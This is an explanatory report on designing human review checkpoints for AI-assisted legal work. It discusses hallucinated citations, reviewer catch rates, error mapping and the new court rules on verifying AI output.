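# Where to Put Human Review in AI-Assisted Professional Work, and When Users Trust the Output

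## Human checks, trust and reliance in AI-assisted work

Professionals who use artificial intelligence (AI) usually remain responsible for the result. A lawyer signs the brief and a doctor signs the report, even if AI helped write it. Human review means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before the result takes effect. Few people have time to examine everything, so an organisation that adopts AI has to choose where in the work review happens, who does it and what the reviewer can see. It also has to know how people behave when they use the tool, because review does little good if the reviewer accepts whatever appears on the screen.

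A check is a point in a workflow where a person examines an AI system's output or planned action and has the power to change or stop it. The reviewer is the person who carries out the check, whether or not they asked for the output. The end user is the professional or layperson who uses the output in their own work, and is often also the reviewer. Technical staff are the people who build, configure, test or maintain the system, such as engineers and data scientists.

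How much a check can achieve depends on who performs it. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) sort legal uses of AI by user (judge, lawyer or member of the public) and by purpose, which may be a task such as searching or a judgment such as whether someone is liable. They see the most promise in use by lawyers, who can tell a sound legal answer from a merely plausible one when members of the public usually cannot. Law firms also already have partners who correct the work of juniors. The paper compares the AI system to a fast, cheap and somewhat error-prone first-year associate.

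### One research task, step by step

In an ordinary legal research task, a client sues a former business partner, and the partner's lawyers ask the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the legal time limit. The client's lawyer thinks the time during which the partner was hiding the facts should not count toward that limit. She has to find out whether the courts of her state accept that argument, and then file a brief that makes it. The work has eight steps, and a human check could be added at any of them.

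| Step | What an AI tool might do | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Turn the lawyer's notes into a research question | Whether it names the right state, claim and dates |
| Search | Find cases and statutes | Whether the search covered the right courts and found the cases she already knows |
| Read | Summarise each case | The summary against the opinion itself |
| Synthesise | Combine the cases into one statement of the rule | Whether the cases support that rule together |
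| Draft | Write the argument | Whether any sentence claims more than its source |
| Check citations | Compare each citation with a database | Whether each case exists, matches its quotation and is still good law |
| Sign | Usually nothing | Whether she is ready to answer for the whole document |
| File | Submit the brief to the court's electronic system | Whether the right version is going to the right court |

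Software can do the sixth step too, and then a person may still need to check the software's result.

The step at which a person reviews the work affects which errors they can notice. Suppose the tool mistakenly framed the research question under a neighbouring state's law. A reviewer who checks only the citations could approve them all, because the cases exist and the quotations match. Reading the research question would have exposed the mistake within a minute. At signing, the lawyer sees the whole finished document but not the search or the discarded cases. Under New York's court rules, the signer nonetheless vouches for the review by signing.

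### How much of the work the machine does

Engineers had to decide which steps to automate long before generative AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework that researchers still use. It divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

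In the research task, searching is acquisition, reading and synthesising are analysis, choosing and drafting the argument are selection, and filing is action. Framing the question and signing fit the scheme less well. Our lawyer might let software run the whole search, accept its summaries as a first pass, ask it for three possible arguments and pick one herself, and file by hand. Another lawyer might let the same product choose the argument as well, and would then need checks in different places.

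Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human work rather than just replacing part of it. Their main tests for a design are therefore its effects on people: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors are secondary. A lawyer who has not read the cases is less able to notice a bad summary of them. Koenecke and colleagues raise a related worry about judges, who may form their views partly by sifting the material.

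The four-stage framework has critics. In a debate with another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The framework leaves out the deadlines, budgets and hierarchies of a law office. It is still useful for deciding where to put a check, but much less useful for predicting what a tired associate will do when she reaches it.

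Where to put human review becomes a more pressing question with agents, which are AI systems that plan and take several steps with tools. An agent might research the law, draft a document, look for weaknesses and revise it without a person checking in between. Unless someone designs a stop for review, the lawyer first sees the work at the end. One American attorney quoted in Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) was happy to prompt a tool and review its result, but felt that agents removed too much oversight. So far only 16% of law firms use agents, and another 19% plan to, according to *AI in the legal profession* (Black, 2026), a summary of the same survey.

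### How a legal research tool arrives at an answer

Most of these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write piece by piece. Without access to a library, it composes a citation as it does any other phrase, from patterns in the text it learned from. Raconteur's *Is the jury still out on generative AI in the legal sector* recounts that in 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca admitted that ChatGPT had invented six cases in their brief.

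Specialised legal tools combine a language model with a search, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The vendor usually cuts its library of cases and statutes into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. When the lawyer types a question, the software converts it into numbers too and fetches the closest passages, often using an ordinary keyword search as well. It sends those passages to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model then writes an answer with links to its sources.

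This makes wholly invented cases less likely, and it gives the lawyer something to open and read. The answer can still be wrong, for reasons that follow from the design:

- The library may lack the decision that matters. Koenecke and colleagues describe court documents scattered across providers and jurisdictions, some of them only as poor scans.
- The search looks for similar language, which is no measure of legal authority. A case may match the question closely and be useless because a later ruling overturned or limited it. To spot that, the software needs reliable records of dates, courts and the links between rulings.
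- A passage cut from its surroundings can mislead. It may come from a dissent, or from the paragraph where the judge sets out the losing side's argument.
- The model still composes new sentences, and the retrieved passages do not strictly limit what it writes. It can overstate a holding or attach a real citation to a claim that the case does not support.

Our lawyer might receive a genuine decision of her state's highest court, accurately quoted, that accepts her argument about hidden facts. If the same court narrowed the rule three years later and the search missed the later decision, the advice would be wrong even though the link opens and the quotation matches. Koenecke and colleagues mention systems that return only direct quotations as one remedy. These would stop the model from rewording the law, but someone would still have to check whether the software had picked the right passages.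 Such failures are common enough to plan for. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries.

### How many lawyers work this way

Thomson Reuters found that, among legal professionals who use generative AI, 80% use it for legal research, 74% for document review, 73% for summarising documents and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. These uses cover most of the middle steps of the eight-step task.

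Estimates of how many lawyers use AI at all vary widely, partly because some surveys count organisations and others count people. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters survey* (2025) reports that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI in early 2025, up from 14% in 2024. (Williams presents these figures as shares of legal professionals, but they are shares of organisations.) By late 2025, the figure was 40% across all the professions Thomson Reuters surveys, up from 22% a year earlier. Those professions include tax, risk and government as well as law. The figure was 41% for law firms and 47% for corporate legal departments.

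Counts of individual users are higher. The legal technology company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025 (LawSites, *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year*, 2026). According to the ABA Journal, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% the year before, while only 46% of firms had put such tools in place. Some of these people are presumably using tools their firm didn't supply, and checks built into the firm's own software will miss that work. Surveys later in 2026 found higher use, at 83% of more than 700 lawyers in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) and 94% of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in LexisNexis' *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026). Regular use is lower in at least one group. *New survey finds just over half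 of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that only about half of those alumni regularly use AI at work.

Several of these companies sell AI tools to lawyers. Thomson Reuters also drew its sample from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, so its percentages are probably too high for the profession as a whole. All the surveys that repeat a question over time show change in the same direction.

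### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Use is a loose measure of reliance, because a lawyer who asks a tool for cases and then reads every one counts as a user, just like a lawyer who pastes the answer into a brief. Opinions don't settle how much lawyers rely on AI either. In the LexisNexis survey, 94% use AI, but 83% worry about lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated information.

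Automation researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, and reliance is acting on its output. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and measure reliance by watching what they do. The standard account, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), describes trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with perceived risk, confidence in one's own ability and the circumstances of the work. For example, a lawyer may distrust a tool but file its draft anyway because it is eleven at night, or trust it but reread every case because the judge is known to be strict.

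Trust still matters because, according to Lee and See's abstract, it guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. For example, nobody in a law office can trace why a language model wrote a particular sentence.

Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts output that is right and rejects output that is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance. Rejecting right output, or redoing it from scratch, is underreliance, which wastes time and can leave a brief weaker than the tool's version. Lee and See used the broader terms misuse and disuse for these two failures. They also warned that reliance comes in degrees. Our lawyer, for example, might keep the tool's list of cases but throw away its summaries. An override is when a reviewer rejects or changes AI output, which can correct an error or be a mistake itself.

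### Two fractions

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates right from wrong:

catch rate = wrong outputs detected / all wrong outputs

false alarm rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose the draft brief makes 100 statements about what cases hold, and a careful later reading shows that 20 are wrong. The reviewer's decisions might look like this.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
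|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Statement is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The reviewer's catch rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 4/80, or 5%. Accepting the other five wrong statements is overreliance, and striking out four correct ones is underreliance.

Both fractions are needed to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but a false alarm rate of 100%. One who accepts everything raises no false alarms and decides correctly on 80 statements out of 100, but lets all 20 errors reach the court. The same is true of software that looks for errors. Williams describes a benchmark of citation checkers in which the most sensitive system found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

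A firm also cannot calculate the two rates from its own records. This reviewer accepted 81 of 100 statements, but a flawless tool with a fussy reviewer could produce the same 81%. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. To calculate either rate, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, including the ones that everybody missed. Both rates also depend on what counts as one output. If the whole brief is one output, a single false citation can make it wrong, even if the other 99 statements are good.

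### Trust that fits the task

Lee and See advised that trust should be calibrated, and defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". They added the idea of functional specificity, which means trusting particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. Our lawyer might have good grounds to trust her tool to fetch a case by name, weaker grounds to trust its summary of a long opinion, and almost none to trust its report that no later case changed the rule. She would then spend her checking time on the last of these.

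Users can't easily build this kind of trust from experience, because experience with one task may not carry over to the next. Williams, who works at an appellate court in New York, imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The lawyer then uses a tool tuned to one state's law for filings in another. Both tasks feel familiar to her, but she has no record of good results with either. The vendor may also change the model without changing the product's name.

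Williams notes that lawyers have an advantage over airline pilots, for example, because they can examine the output before relying on it, so verification can replace trust. That works well for a citation, which takes a minute to look up. But to find out whether the tool missed a controlling case, a lawyer has to repeat the search she wanted to delegate. To know where she can safely check less, she needs data on how often a given tool fails at a given legal task, and Williams thinks such data mostly does not exist. The published studies cover a few products at single points in time. Without those failure rates, he argues, she must either verify everything or accept a significant risk.

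## Mapping the work and the errors AI brings into it

Before adding a check to a workflow, a designer has to find out how people do the work now and where they already catch mistakes. Some checks are official, such as a partner's review of an associate's draft. Others are by-products of the work. A lawyer who reads thirty opinions to find the four she needs will also notice that two courts disagree, or that a recent ruling changed the rule. If software takes over the reading, this informal check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

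### Ways to study the work

Task analysis means breaking a job into steps and recording each step's goal, the information and decisions that go into it, and who receives the result. The eight-step table of the research task is a simple example. An analyst can begin with written procedures and then correct them with the people who do the work. The most useful product for placing checks is a list of the handovers and the steps that are hard to undo. Filing a brief is hard to undo because our lawyer cannot quietly take it back from the court, whereas she can reword a badly framed research question in seconds.

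In contextual inquiry, a researcher sits beside people at their desks, watches them do real tasks and asks questions as they work. This reveals habits that people don't mention because they no longer notice them. Our lawyer might sincerely say that she reads every case she cites, while an observer sees her read only the paragraph that the search software highlighted. The observer might also learn that she checks citations last, at night, with the deadline two hours away. A designer planning to add another check at that point would want to know this. However, observation takes time, and client confidentiality makes it hard to arrange in a law office. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching.

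A semi-structured interview follows a prepared list of topics but leaves room for follow-up questions. It is an inexpensive way to learn why people accept one tool and refuse another, and which mistakes they fear. It is weak evidence of what they actually do, so designers should observe the work to confirm any checks that people describe.

### What lawyers say about their own checks

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers for 45 to 60 minutes each about how they verify facts, such as who really owns a company that a client wants to buy. The lawyers handle transactions and compliance rather than court cases, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. Thirteen of the 18 had two years' experience or less, so the findings may not describe senior lawyers. They also may not describe other countries, because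 the lawyers look companies up in Chinese databases.

This work already involved many checks before AI. The lawyers compare a client's contracts and accounts with public records, and they interview executives to find out what the documents leave out. Twelve of the 18 called site visits critical in large deals. Most of the lawyers now use generative AI for peripheral tasks, such as getting an overview of an unfamiliar industry, search keywords or a first list of risks in a contract. Ten said it saves time on routine documents. One said the job used to start from zero and now starts from a draft, which means reviewing replaces some of the writing.

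They would not let AI decide whether a fact is true or complete, because they are personally accountable for it. Fourteen raised concerns about confidentiality. Some lawyers remove names and trade secrets by hand before they upload a contract, and one pointed out that a client can forbid the use of AI. Some also found that tracing every AI citation to its source could take longer than doing the verification themselves. When it does, the check may be effective but leave no reason to use the tool.

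Most of the controls the lawyers asked for concern sources. They wanted a link, date or screenshot for each factual statement, and a way to click from a conclusion to the full text behind it. One lawyer wanted the software to label information from an official website as 99% credible. Such a label would only help if someone had measured how often information with that label is wrong. Han and colleagues add that software should distinguish text it copied from text it inferred, and should ask the lawyer to confirm before it organises the evidence in its own way. They acknowledge that what lawyers say in interviews may differ from what they do, and recommend observational studies.

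*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how fieldwork can change the question. It studies American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. The researchers interviewed 16 current or former defenders and one investigator between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the paper's current version. They gave participants realistic cases and observed their reasoning, which comes closer to practice than asking for opinions.

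The researchers began with questions about legal research because the literature on legal AI concentrates on it. They widened their questions after early interviews showed that research was only part of the job. Sixteen of the 17 participants were eager for help with evidence, such as hours of body-camera footage or a case file of over a hundred thousand records. They saw less use for AI in court or in defence strategy. One defender noted that a lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to check a tool's suggestion. Another described working out strategy by walking to five colleagues' offices and having five conversations, which are also a form of checking, although no procedure lists them.

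Every participant wanted human verification of AI output. But 59% had never used AI professionally, so many were describing checks they would want rather than checks they perform. Some of the proposed checks would also miss errors. For example, participants said they would search an AI transcript for a keyword and then play the recording at that point to confirm it. This can catch a wrong word but not a remark the software failed to transcribe.

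### Errors on the page and errors of absence

Once the steps are clear, the designer can build an error map. It lists what might go wrong at each step, how often each error happens (frequency), how much harm it does (severity) and how likely someone is to catch it in time (detectability). Williams takes these three measures from engineering risk analysis and applies them to legal AI.

Williams also separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is something wrong in the output, such as an invented case, an altered quotation or a misstated holding, and a reviewer can check the sentence against a source. An error of omission is something missing from the output, such as a controlling case that the search never found. Every sentence in the answer may be true, so checking them against sources does not reveal the omission. He concludes that reviewing the output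 cannot find such errors even in principle.

He is right about reading, but some remedies take less work than repeating the whole search. Suppose our lawyer's tool has missed the later ruling that narrowed her rule. If she looks up the favourable decision in a citator, a database that lists later cases citing each case, the ruling should appear. A citator can't help if the missing authority cites none of the cases she has found. An expert may still notice the gap, but only if she already knows the case.

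Lawyers can measure omissions when software sorts documents for disclosure to the other side. Suppose a company has a million documents and the software marks 50,000 as relevant, of which 45,000 really are. Lawyers then read a random 1,000 of the 950,000 rejected documents and find five relevant ones. That suggests the software missed about 4,750 relevant documents, so it found 45,000 of roughly 49,750, or about 90%. Courts have accepted such statistical evidence for over a decade. The method works poorly for legal research. Perhaps ten opinions out of millions bear on the question, so a random sample of the rejected opinions would almost never include the one that decides the case.

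### How often legal tools are wrong

The best-known figures come from researchers at Stanford and Yale. In their tests, which Williams cites, general-purpose language models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly. The 17–33% range for commercial legal research tools comes from a later study. Sources such as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quote that range in the present tense, but it is better treated as historical because the article came out in 2025 and the products have changed since. It is not safe to assume that today's rate is the same or lower.

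Some evidence suggests that newer models are not always better. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations*, gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The study tested the default models for free users, not legal research products, and included no models released in 2026.

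A rate per citation looks small until someone writes a whole brief. If 6.57% of citations are invented and each is independent of the others, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 ≈ 74%

At the 1.23% rate, the chance is about 22%. Invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both figures too high. A lawyer still can't skip the lookup at either rate. The newer models also cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones, so each lookup takes longer.

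The definition in this experiment leaves out real cases cited for points they do not support. Several public defenders considered such errors harder to spot than invented cases. One told Cheong and colleagues about asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a plausible answer but cited a case that did not support it. The Stanford and Yale tests count these errors together with others, so their figures include no separate rate.

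### Which errors a checker finds

There is better evidence on which kinds of error are harder to detect, although it concerns software rather than people. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark of citation checkers that Williams describes. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half, and added 300 statements of case holdings, most of them wrong, that language models had written. AI agents with access to a free case database and web search then tried to find the errors.

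In the paper's current version, an agent running GPT-5 found the largest share of the errors, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. For every 100 errors, it would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

Most of the agents found over 80% of invented cases and mismatched names. They were much worse at finding wrong page numbers within real cases. Even GPT-5 found only 52.8% of these, partly because the free database often lacks the official page numbers. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, while weaker models caught around half. The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that the human lawyers had made in the original briefs, so law firms' own citation checks missed errors before AI too.

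Checkers do much better when they have the right document in front of them. *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gave seven language models the full text of a New York decision and a short description of what it held, then asked whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model was 97% accurate on 3,396 descriptions. Across the models, missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and the most mistakes came on descriptions that mentioned an invented but plausible precedent. An AI model wrote these descriptions following set instructions, so errors in real briefs may be messier.

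Neither experiment showed the errors to lawyers. A person with a good database may be better than the agents at finding a page number, but may be much worse at comparing forty holdings with forty opinions when tired.

### What reaches the courts

The largest collection of real errors is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The database counts decisions rather than sanctions or faulty filings, and many entries end in a warning.

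In a copy of the database from early May 2026, 42 of the 50 most recent entries involve fabricated material, almost always case law. Fifteen involve a misrepresented source and 12 a false quotation, with some entries in more than one group. None records a failure to find a relevant case. Judges and opposing lawyers can look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist, but they may never learn that an AI tool caused a weak argument. The database is therefore good evidence of which errors are detected, but not of which are most common.

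Lawyers who use specialised legal software also appear in the database. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 587 entries involving American lawyers and found that only 117 name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. We can't use these numbers to rank the tools by risk, because most entries name no tool and nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with each product.

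Accounts differ on whether the problem is still growing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total reached 1,398 by early May 2026 and 1,545 on 4 June, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill reports 2,184 on 10 October. (Williams gives a figure of over 2,293 in July, which doesn't fit this series. He may have counted something other than cases.)

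Based on these totals, the database grew by about five cases a day both from January to early May and from June to October. American figures show a similar pattern. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* reports a rise from 25 cases in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter, and nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026.

The number of cases climbed steeply during 2025 and then levelled off at a high rate. The count for 2026 is therefore well above that for 2025, but the monthly counts within 2026 could show no growth or a slight fall. Charlotin adds some decisions long after their date, so the totals are too rough to settle whether there was a small decline. They are also a poor measure of the tools themselves, since they depend on how many people file AI-written documents and how closely judges look.

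### Evidence that the rules take for granted

These figures bear on Williams's main argument. He studied the rules, ethics opinions, training materials and hearing records that guide lawyers and courts in New York. Many of these rely on knowledge of how tools fail. Legal educators, for example, tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a guide tells legal aid organisations to track error rates themselves. Yet the state bar association admits that no independent studies or benchmarks are available.

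Williams thinks institutions fill this gap with processes such as policies, training courses and sign-offs. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though his or her firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. But the lawyer may just as well have ignored a clear instruction, which a published error rate would not have prevented.

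He also says that the existing studies use methods too different to compare, and that they don't grade how severe the errors are or measure how easy they are to detect. He is right about the methods, since one study counts wrong answers and another counts invented citations.

He is also right about severity, because none of the studies estimates how much harm an error does if it gets through. Court penalties are a poor measure of that harm, because judges punish conduct as well as mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, which Vaquill summarises, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

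Williams's claim about detectability is too strong. The citation benchmark measures catch rates for five kinds of error, and he himself reports that AI checkers reliably find some kinds but not others. These studies don't measure how often human reviewers, on whom the rules rely, catch each kind.

He also overreaches when he says that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Liu and colleagues produced a sound statistic from 8,000 generated citations. But it describes what a model tends to produce, so our lawyer still has to check whether the brief she is reviewing contains a bad citation.

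### An error map for the research task

The map below applies these ideas to our lawyer's brief. "Measured" means a study or count supports the entry, though usually for a different tool or setting. "Guess" means the entry rests on reasoning alone. All errors are of commission unless marked otherwise.

| Step and possible error | Frequency | Severity | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame: the question names the wrong state's law | Guess: rare | Guess: high, since all later work depends on it | Guess: easy now, hard later |
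| Search: the tool misses the ruling that narrowed the rule (omission) | Guess: fairly common | Guess: high | Guess: invisible in the answer, likely to appear in a citator |
| Read: a summary presents the losing side's argument as the holding | Guess: occasional | Guess: high | Measured for AI only: up to 97% accuracy with the full opinion at hand |
| Synthesise: the stated rule goes further than the cases | Measured loosely: 17–33% of answers from older tools were wrong or unsupported for any reason | Guess: high | Guess: hard without reading the cases together |
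| Draft: an invented citation | Measured: 1.2% of citations for GPT-4o at its best, 6.6% for GPT-5.1 | Measured loosely: from a warning to $110,204 for American lawyers | Measured for AI only: most agents find over 80% |
| Draft: a real case cited for something it does not say | Guess: more common than invented cases | Guess: medium to high | Measured for AI only: 83% at best |
| Check citations: the software passes a wrong page number | Measured: the best agent missed 47% | Guess: low | Guess: easy with the official pages open |
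| Sign: the lawyer signs without opening the sources | Guess: unknown, worse near deadlines | Guess: high | Guess: nobody can tell from the document |
| File: the wrong version goes to the court | Guess: rare | Guess: medium | Guess: easy |

Only seven of the 27 entries are based on measurements. Three of the seven concern invented citations, which are among the easiest errors to check. None of the seven covers the search step, where a mistake could lose the case. A firm that copied the court database's emphasis would put most of its effort into confirming that cases exist and would learn little about what its tools fail to find.

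A firm can replace some of the guesses with its own data. To estimate how often a tool misses a controlling case, it could take research questions its lawyers have already answered thoroughly, update the answers for later rulings, run the questions through the tool and count the misses. Even if the tool misses nothing in a small trial of 20 questions, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The firm would need about 300 questions without a miss to bring that limit down to 1%, and it would have to start again when the vendor changed the model.

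## Checks that courts and professional rules require

An error map helps a firm decide where to put its checks, but the firm must keep those that courts and professional bodies require, even if they look like a poor use of time. In litigation, most of the required checks apply when a lawyer signs a court filing, and the basic duty is older than generative AI. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil lawsuits in American federal trial courts. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims.

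Rule 11 does not specify what a reasonable inquiry involves. The newer rules add some detail, but they differ on what must be checked, who must check it and what counts as proof.

### Verification that varies with the tool and the task

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. The opinion is advisory, because each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules, but it covers even work that no judge will see, such as a memo to a client.

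Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and they must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Williams quotes a passage that allows less review when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against her own reading and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

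A firm can therefore use measured performance to justify a lighter check. But the opinion doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. A few flawless summaries prove little, so a firm that wants to rely on this passage needs to test the tool on many documents and record which version it tested.

Lawyers have less discretion when the output goes to a court. Under the opinion, they are then expected to review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including any omission of controlling authority. According to Williams, the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which also bears on omissions. Neither document explains how much extra searching is enough.

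### What a signature certifies

In the New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the state's chief administrative judge added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Its policy is that courts should not prohibit people from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose it, because the ordinary duties apply to every paper. Individual courts may adopt a model rule in the appendix, under which a signature certifies that the paper was carefully reviewed and contains no "fabricated or fictitious" cases, statutes or other material. In other New York courts, a signature certifies only that the paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument, as older rules require.

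The model rule requires the attorney or party who used the AI tool to do the review, but whoever signs the certificate vouches for it. In a law firm, an associate may have used the tool while a partner signs. The partner may not have seen the review, so she needs some record of it.

Florida adopted a statewide rule about the accuracy of the finished filing. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and a companion opinion changed what a signature on a filing means, effective 15 June 2026. Under amended Rule 2.515, signers represent that they have read the document and that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people without lawyers, and it does not mention AI. Signers vouch for the document's good grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the new representation about authorities has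 no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation.

The court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure and certification rules, which had varied from court to court. Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit, for example, had required filers to name the AI program and certify that they had independently verified all factual assertions as well as the law. The new promise covers only legal authorities, so for facts Florida now relies on the older, vaguer promise that there are good grounds for the filing.

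Other places still favour disclosure. According to The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could*, the federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a proposal by New York legislators, despite the court system's policy, to require a separate affidavit for any filing drafted with generative AI. Disclosure may help a judge decide which filings to read with more suspicion, but it doesn't show where the errors are.

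The federal appeals court in Denver, known as the Tenth Circuit, has the most demanding rule of this group. It posted its new Rule 46.5 in November 2026. From 1 January 2027, a signature there will certify that a human independently verified four things, which Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) lists:

- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the point for which the filing cites it;
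- the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The third item is the most important addition because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists without opening it, but she has to read the opinion to know whether it supports the point she cites it for. By comparison, Texas's draft rule would cover only fabricated citations, quotations and holdings. Baker Botts notes that the Texas court expected the rule to take effect in October 2026 but has not yet issued a final order.

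The Tenth Circuit's September proposal applied only to documents prepared with generative AI, but the final text, which Baker Botts quotes, also covers documents prepared without it. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) still describes the rule as limited to documents prepared with generative AI.

*Dec v. Mullin*, a case from another appeals court, supports the broader wording. A lawyer cited two nonexistent cases but denied using AI. He later said he had copied them from another brief, which nobody could locate (Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026)). If he was telling the truth, a certificate required only of AI users would not have applied to him. It also wouldn't apply to our lawyer if she pasted in a paragraph from a colleague's old brief without knowing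 how the colleague wrote it.

The rules also differ on who may do the checking. The Tenth Circuit requires "a human", which on its face could be a paralegal. One judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, which is within that circuit, accepts review by "the filer or another human" under the court's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Guidance from the State Bar of California requires review by a lawyer.

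| Rule or guidance | What someone must check | Who checks | When | Required proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | AI output, to a degree that suits the tool and task | The lawyer, who may draw on others' expertise | Before relying on it or submitting it | None specified |
| New York model rule, where adopted | That the paper contains nothing fabricated | The attorney or party who used AI | Before signing | Signature |
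| Florida Rule 2.515 | That authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not specified, but the signer must read the document | By filing | Signature |
| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5, from 2027 | Existence, accuracy, support and compliance | A human | Before filing | Signature |
| California State Bar guidance | All AI output, including analysis and citations | A lawyer | Before submission | None specified |

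None of these requirements calls for a log of the review, but judges ask for that kind of detail after something goes wrong. A firm that records who opened which opinion, and when, will be able to provide it.

The three signature rules also mainly cover what the filing contains. If our lawyer's tool has missed the later ruling that narrowed her rule, the promise she makes in Florida about her authorities would probably still be true. In the Tenth Circuit, a judge might say that her favourable case no longer supports her point, but she would learn this only by searching for later decisions. Lawyers have a separate ethical duty to tell the court about controlling decisions against them, but only those they know about. Missing the ruling therefore falls mainly under the general duty of competence, which doesn't specify a check.

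### How required checks fail in practice

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal decided in July 2026, a lawyer's office checked his opening brief too early, and the brief he filed contained invented quotations on a central point. The office had a protocol for verifying AI output against primary sources, and his paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft. He then used AI to add more quotations during breaks in another trial. He said he had asked her to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The decision, which Reason reprints at length, describes this as the office's "communication error".

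The paralegal approved one version of the brief, and the text then changed. Firms can guard against this by locking the text before the citation check. If late changes are unavoidable, software can compare the final version with the checked one and list every added or altered citation and quotation, so nobody has to remember a short conversation to know what still needs checking.

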